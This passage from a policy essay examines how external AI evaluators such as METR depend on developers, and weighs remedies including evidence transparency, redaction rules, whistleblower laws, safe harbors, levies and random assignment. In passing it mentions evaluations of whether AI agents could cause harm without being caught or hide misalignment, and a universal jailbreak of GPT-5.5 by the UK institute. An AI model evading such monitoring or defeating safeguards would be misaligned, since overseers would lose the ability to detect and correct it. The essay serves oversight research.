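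Meta's election study is the closest match for embedded evaluation. METR's access to internal documents and staff interviews at Anthropic gave it some advantages over the academics who worked with Meta. The academics had more control over their text than METR had over its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. They could also return to other research if Meta ended the partnership, while METR's main purpose is to assess risks that it often can't see without a developer's help.

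Facebook's suspension of the New York University team is a weaker parallel, because the company had never invited the team and had told it to stop. New America resembles an evaluator mainly because several of its projects depend on one company's goodwill. If METR's monitoring team angers OpenAI, METR researchers studying alignment there may suffer too.

Heiss and Freiling argue that social media companies' exclusive control of data has no direct equivalent in food or drug research, where scientists can often produce their own data. AI developers have the same exclusive control over their unreleased models. The economists in Gujarat could find out how much the auditors were hiding because a second team could retake the readings at the factory, but outsiders cannot repeat METR's assessment of Anthropic from the redacted version.

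## Proposals to reduce evaluators' dependence

Outsiders could rely less on an evaluator's independence if they could check more of its work. In September 2026, Ajeya Cotra argued on this basis, in a personal capacity, for what she calls evidence transparency.

### Publishing the evidence

Cotra thinks it is too early to talk about "verifying" developers' safety claims, because most are too vague to verify or disprove. She would rather evaluators worked like scientists, looking for evidence about a risk in many ways and publishing as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust an evaluator not to lie, but they could form their own view on the hard scientific questions.

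She expects three benefits. First, developers could copy each other's safety methods, which they now learn about mainly from public papers and reports because rivals find it socially and legally hard to share details in private. Second, scientists outside the companies, who have much less to gain from faster development than developers' employees do, could join the debate about standards. Third, and most relevant to dependence, published evidence makes it harder for a developer to get away with hiring a lenient evaluator, because nobody can tell a tough investigation from a friendly one when the evaluator publishes only a verdict.

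Evidence is also harder to soften than a verdict. A nervous director can easily change "serious" to "notable", but can do little to a transcript except leave it out. Evidence transparency doesn't prevent that omission or stop a company from withdrawing silently before publication. Cotra concedes that redactions and staff shortages will always leave gaps. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack described its methods but didn't include the prompts or code behind the analysis.

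In October, METR published a proposal for assessments of this kind, with the stated purpose of informing the public. They would cover three questions about a developer's internal use of AI: whether the developer's own incidents point to worse misalignment that training may have hidden, whether its agents could cause serious harm without being caught, and how much automation is speeding up the growth of capabilities. The approach also includes the rule METR applied in its November reports on Anthropic, that an evaluator may tell readers about redactions and how much its findings depend on them.

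This helps much less if developers redact often, even when most of the redactions are honest. The hypothetical evaluator detects serious problems in 160 of 1,000 models but publishes only 80 of those findings. Suppose developers redacted the other 80, and the evaluator says in each of those reports that something important is missing. If only 20 reports on sound models carry the same notice, then 80 of the 100 reports with a notice conceal a serious problem, and a regulator knows which models to investigate. But if developers also cut trade secrets from 320 reports on sound models, only 80 of the 400 reports with a notice conceal a serious problem. That is 20%, the same as the chance that a model had a serious problem before testing.

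It matters what a developer can cut from an evaluator's report. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives the terms for METR's embedded team at Anthropic. The company can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, such as customers' data, privileged legal communications and information about model architecture. METR can publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they are justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. These terms are much better for readers than those for METR's November reports, from which Anthropic could remove "any non-public information". A nine-day gap in monitoring, like the one the fictional evaluator Northgate found, fits none of the three example categories.

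Still, nobody can overrule Anthropic if METR calls a redaction unjustified. The new terms have also not been tested in a difficult case. The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues had no redactions, but they called it "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on the company's internal Risk Report.

In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (2026) considers a far more radical proposal from the AI Futures Project's plan for the United States and China to regulate AI jointly. Roughly, everyone could see anything that any AI researcher could see, and anyone could run the same experiments. Evaluators would no longer depend on developers for access, because nobody would need permission. But the plan is an arms control agreement between two governments, and no evaluator could negotiate anything like it with a company. Without the rest of the agreement, this transparency would also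 give every developer its rivals' best ideas.

### Laws on evaluation and whistleblowing

Terms set by law are more secure for evaluators than terms set by a developer, because a developer can offer worse terms next year but can't change a law by itself. However, existing laws give evaluators less than one might expect.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they use outside evaluators, and report how far outsiders were involved in assessing each new frontier model. A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so. If a developer redacts a required document, it must describe the nature of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as it can without revealing what it redacted,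 and keep the full text for five years. This redaction requirement resembles METR's rule, but it applies to developers' own documents, not to an evaluator's report.

SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues if they reasonably believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. SB 53 doesn't cover Northgate's staff, because they don't work for the developer. It also doesn't protect an engineer who tells Northgate about the nine days. But if the developer promised continuous monitoring in its framework, the gap might be a violation, and an engineer on the safety team could then report it to the attorney general.

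New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar to California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California generally gives them 15 days, and it sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. It doesn't require outside evaluation or add whistleblower protection, though New York's labor law already protects employees and many individual contractors who report a danger to a public body.

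The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta refused. Signers promise to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for an evaluator without finding one. After release, they promise to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, its reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards, though the developer still picks the evaluators.

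The EU AI Act is binding. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it and fine a developer that refuses. It is less clear how far these powers extend to models that a developer uses only internally.

| Law or code | Outside evaluation | Whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers must disclose it but needn't use it | Safety staff can report to authorities and some colleagues |
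| New York's RAISE Act | Same approach as California | Relies on existing labor law |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Signers promise it, with exceptions; the Commission can order its own | EU law covers employees, contractors and contractors' staff |

The EU's whistleblower law is the only one of these that comes close to the fourth principle of the *Right to Warn* letter, because it can protect someone who goes public after official channels have failed.

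U.S. federal proposals could strengthen these rights or remove them. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report AI security weaknesses or violations, and would stop companies from making them sign that protection away. Other bills would override state laws. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported in April that Representative Jay Obernolte was close to releasing one that was hundreds of pages long. Representative Sam Liccardo wouldn't co-sponsor it because he thought it lacked the requirements for a "race to the top" on safety. The draft that Anthropic circulated in the autumn would also have overridden a good deal of state law.

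Unlike the California and New York laws, an Illinois bill would require a check on whether AI developers follow their own safety policies. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, endorsed the bill. AVERI promotes auditing but doesn't carry out audits, so it doesn't depend on developers for access.

### Safe harbors for uninvited testers

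In 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked developers for two promises to protect people who test released products without an agreement. Under a legal safe harbor, a developer wouldn't sue researchers who acted in good faith and followed rules on privacy and responsible disclosure. Under a technical safe harbor, it wouldn't ban them. The technical safe harbor is harder to arrange because a researcher trying to break a safeguard looks just like a criminal doing it. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for researchers in advance, or that an independent reviewer could hear appeals against bans.

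OpenAI extended its legal promise to some research on model safety after seeing an early draft. The EU code now has a broader version. Its signers promise not to retaliate legally or technically against outside evaluators for testing a model after release or publishing the results, provided the evaluators follow rules much like those Longpre and colleagues had in mind. A developer may normally delay publication by at most 30 business days, about as long as Northgate gave its developer between the private letter in June and the public report in July.

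Developers have been keener on bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. Transformer noted that OpenAI had launched one for universal jailbreaks, single methods that defeat all of its biology safeguards. Bounties get flaws fixed, but they can also stop testers from discussing their findings publicly. Participants in an earlier OpenAI biology bounty, for GPT-5, got permission to test the model and perhaps a prize, but had to keep their prompts, results and findings confidential under a nondisclosure agreement.

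A safe harbor would have helped Reid Southen, the artist Midjourney banned, but it would help METR much less, because METR's main worry is that a developer might not invite it to test the next unreleased model.

### Who pays and who chooses

Money for evaluation is becoming less scarce. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, nearly three times what METR raised in the six months to August. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

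One option is a pooled fund. Developers would pay into it, and trustees whom they didn't appoint would hire the evaluators. An evaluator that angered one developer wouldn't lose a customer. But if payments were voluntary, developers could stop paying, so the fund would have the same reason to keep them happy that a single evaluator has now.

A compulsory levy on AI developers would reduce evaluators' dependence on them, and banking offers a precedent. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, runs mostly on fees those banks have to pay. But some lenders could choose their supervisor by changing their legal form. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which also relied on fees and had a reputation for leniency. Congress abolished that office after the financial crisis. A levy therefore needs a rule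 that prevents developers from choosing their evaluators.

Governments can also pay evaluators directly. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reported that METR's funders include government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. When a government pays, the developer is no longer the evaluator's customer, but a government trying to attract AI investment may have its own reasons to prefer a mild report.

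Random assignment deals with selection more directly. In Gujarat, it was part of a package that cut auditors' false reports by about 80%. A public body could keep a list of qualified AI evaluators and draw one at random for each major assessment. Northgate's director would then know that printing the sentence about the nine days would not affect her next assignment. The developer could still be slow to answer her questions, so evaluators would also need a right to the relevant records.

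However, the list would be short. If three organizations could competently test a model for biological risks and two had financial ties to its developer, only one would be eligible for the draw. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter in addition to access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A cheaper start would be to let developers keep choosing their evaluators but have a randomly chosen second team repeat a fifth of the assessments. The first team would not know in advance which ones would be repeated. If each assessment cost $500,000, the repeats would add an average of $100,000 per assessment.

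Bans on financial ties, like METR's ban on donations from developers' employees, are simpler. Waiting periods before an evaluator could take a job with a developer would fill a gap in the field's current disclosure standard. All of these rules shrink an already small pool of experts, so the strictest ones make the most sense for the people who lead an assessment or sign off on its conclusions. Organizations can't ban friendships, but they can require people to disclose them and move people off projects that involve their friends.

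AVERI wants insurers, investors and large customers to insist on audits, so that developers have a commercial reason to accept tough ones. It also proposes four levels of assurance, from a brief, limited check to one that rival governments could rely on in a treaty. These levels would stop a developer from presenting a week of testing as a full audit, but auditors would still depend on developers for access. Fortune reported at AVERI's launch in January 2026 that the organization's own donors included current employees of AI developers, whose donations METR's rules would forbid.

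### Government testers need permission too

The UK's AI Security Institute doesn't need fees or donations from developers and has more technical staff than most evaluators, but it has still relied on developers to give it access to their models. So has its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models under voluntary agreements.

The British institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, was the most capable model in the world on individual hacking tasks. It could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. OpenAI planned to sell the model to the public and rely on its safeguards to block dangerous requests. The institute's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the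 launch version blocked every verified high-severity attack of this kind. But the institute couldn't run the tests it needed to check the final version, and OpenAI released the model anyway.

Transformer argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release, and that no company should make that decision. It also acknowledged that the repaired safeguards might be perfectly good, and that OpenAI had other defenses, such as banning accounts that raise too many red flags. The institute did make its jailbreak public, which an evaluator under a strict contract might not have been able to do. But it had no right to see the finished version and no power to delay the release until it had seen it. A right of access alone would have let the institute tell the public whether the repair worked, perhaps after launch, but OpenAI would still have decided whether to release the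 model.

Developers can also decide which governments can use a model. Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview to American organizations and the British institute, and this restriction worried central banks and intelligence agencies elsewhere. Even within the US government, the NSA was reportedly using Mythos while CISA, the agency that helps defend civilian networks, had no access.

Public testers depend on politicians as well. According to a report that Transformer cited, the US Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run CAISI, then reversed the decision as he was starting the job. His replacement was reportedly Chris Fall, a former director of the Energy Department's Office of Science. Governments that want technical experts also have to recruit from much the same small group of people as METR does.

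### What a bank examiner can do

When Anthropic gave METR's team desks and laptops in October, it compared the team to the resident examiners regulators place inside the largest banks. Their daily routines may be similar, since both work in the offices of the company they examine, read its internal records and talk to its staff.

American bank examiners have legal powers that METR's team lacks. Federal law lets them look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Their agencies can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it and remove its executives. Obstructing an examination is a crime. METR's team can ask for a document and publish a complaint if it doesn't get one, but it would lose its desks if Anthropic ended the arrangement. Gyges writes that "you cannot simply opt out of legally required oversight." In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said its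 priority was the science of evaluation and it wanted to develop methods that governments and other auditors could use.

Gyges adds that the industries societies allow to regulate themselves are mostly ones like film and video games, where government control would threaten free speech, and that none of them says its products endanger human survival. He suggests that Anthropic could at least have signed an agreement giving an auditor enforceable powers beyond publication. Such an agreement might guarantee access for three years and let Anthropic end the contract early only for a serious breach of security. The auditor would still have much less authority than an examiner, but it would have much less reason to fear that one harsh report could end the relationship.

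METR's arrangement informs the public better than bank examination does, because bank examiners' findings are confidential and a bank that published its own safety rating would be breaking the rules. If a government replaced METR with an examiner on the banking model, the examiner could make Anthropic turn its monitoring back on, but the public might never learn that it had been off. Lawmakers could combine enforcement with disclosure by requiring the regulator to publish its evidence, with narrow redactions.

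Legal power doesn't make people willing to criticize the companies they oversee. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. He found that staff were afraid to speak up and too deferential to the banks. Congress had already required senior examiners to wait a year after leaving their agency before working for a bank they had recently overseen, but no such law covers METR's embedded evaluators.

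The table sets these remedies against the main sources of dependence. Social ties are the hardest to do anything about.

| Remedy | Restrictive contracts | Fear of losing access | Money | Social ties | Developers choosing evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish evidence and describe what is missing | Exposes cuts but doesn't prevent them | Makes softened conclusions easier to spot | No effect | Makes bias easier to spot | Exposes lenient evaluators |
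| Narrow redaction categories | Strong | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Whistleblower laws | Protect some reports despite confidentiality | Little; they mainly protect individuals | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Safe harbors | Limit lawsuits | Help with released models only | No effect | No effect | Let uninvited researchers test |
| Pooled fund or levy | No effect | Little | Strong, if payment is compulsory | No effect | Strong only if the fund chooses |
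| Random assignment | No effect | Strong, if the law guarantees access | Strong, if a fund also pays | Little | Strong |
| Bans on financial ties and waiting periods for jobs | No effect | No effect | Strong against the ties they cover | Cover jobs but not friendships | No effect |
| Legal right of access for a public body | Can override them | Strong for that body | Depends on its budget | Little | Strong for that body |
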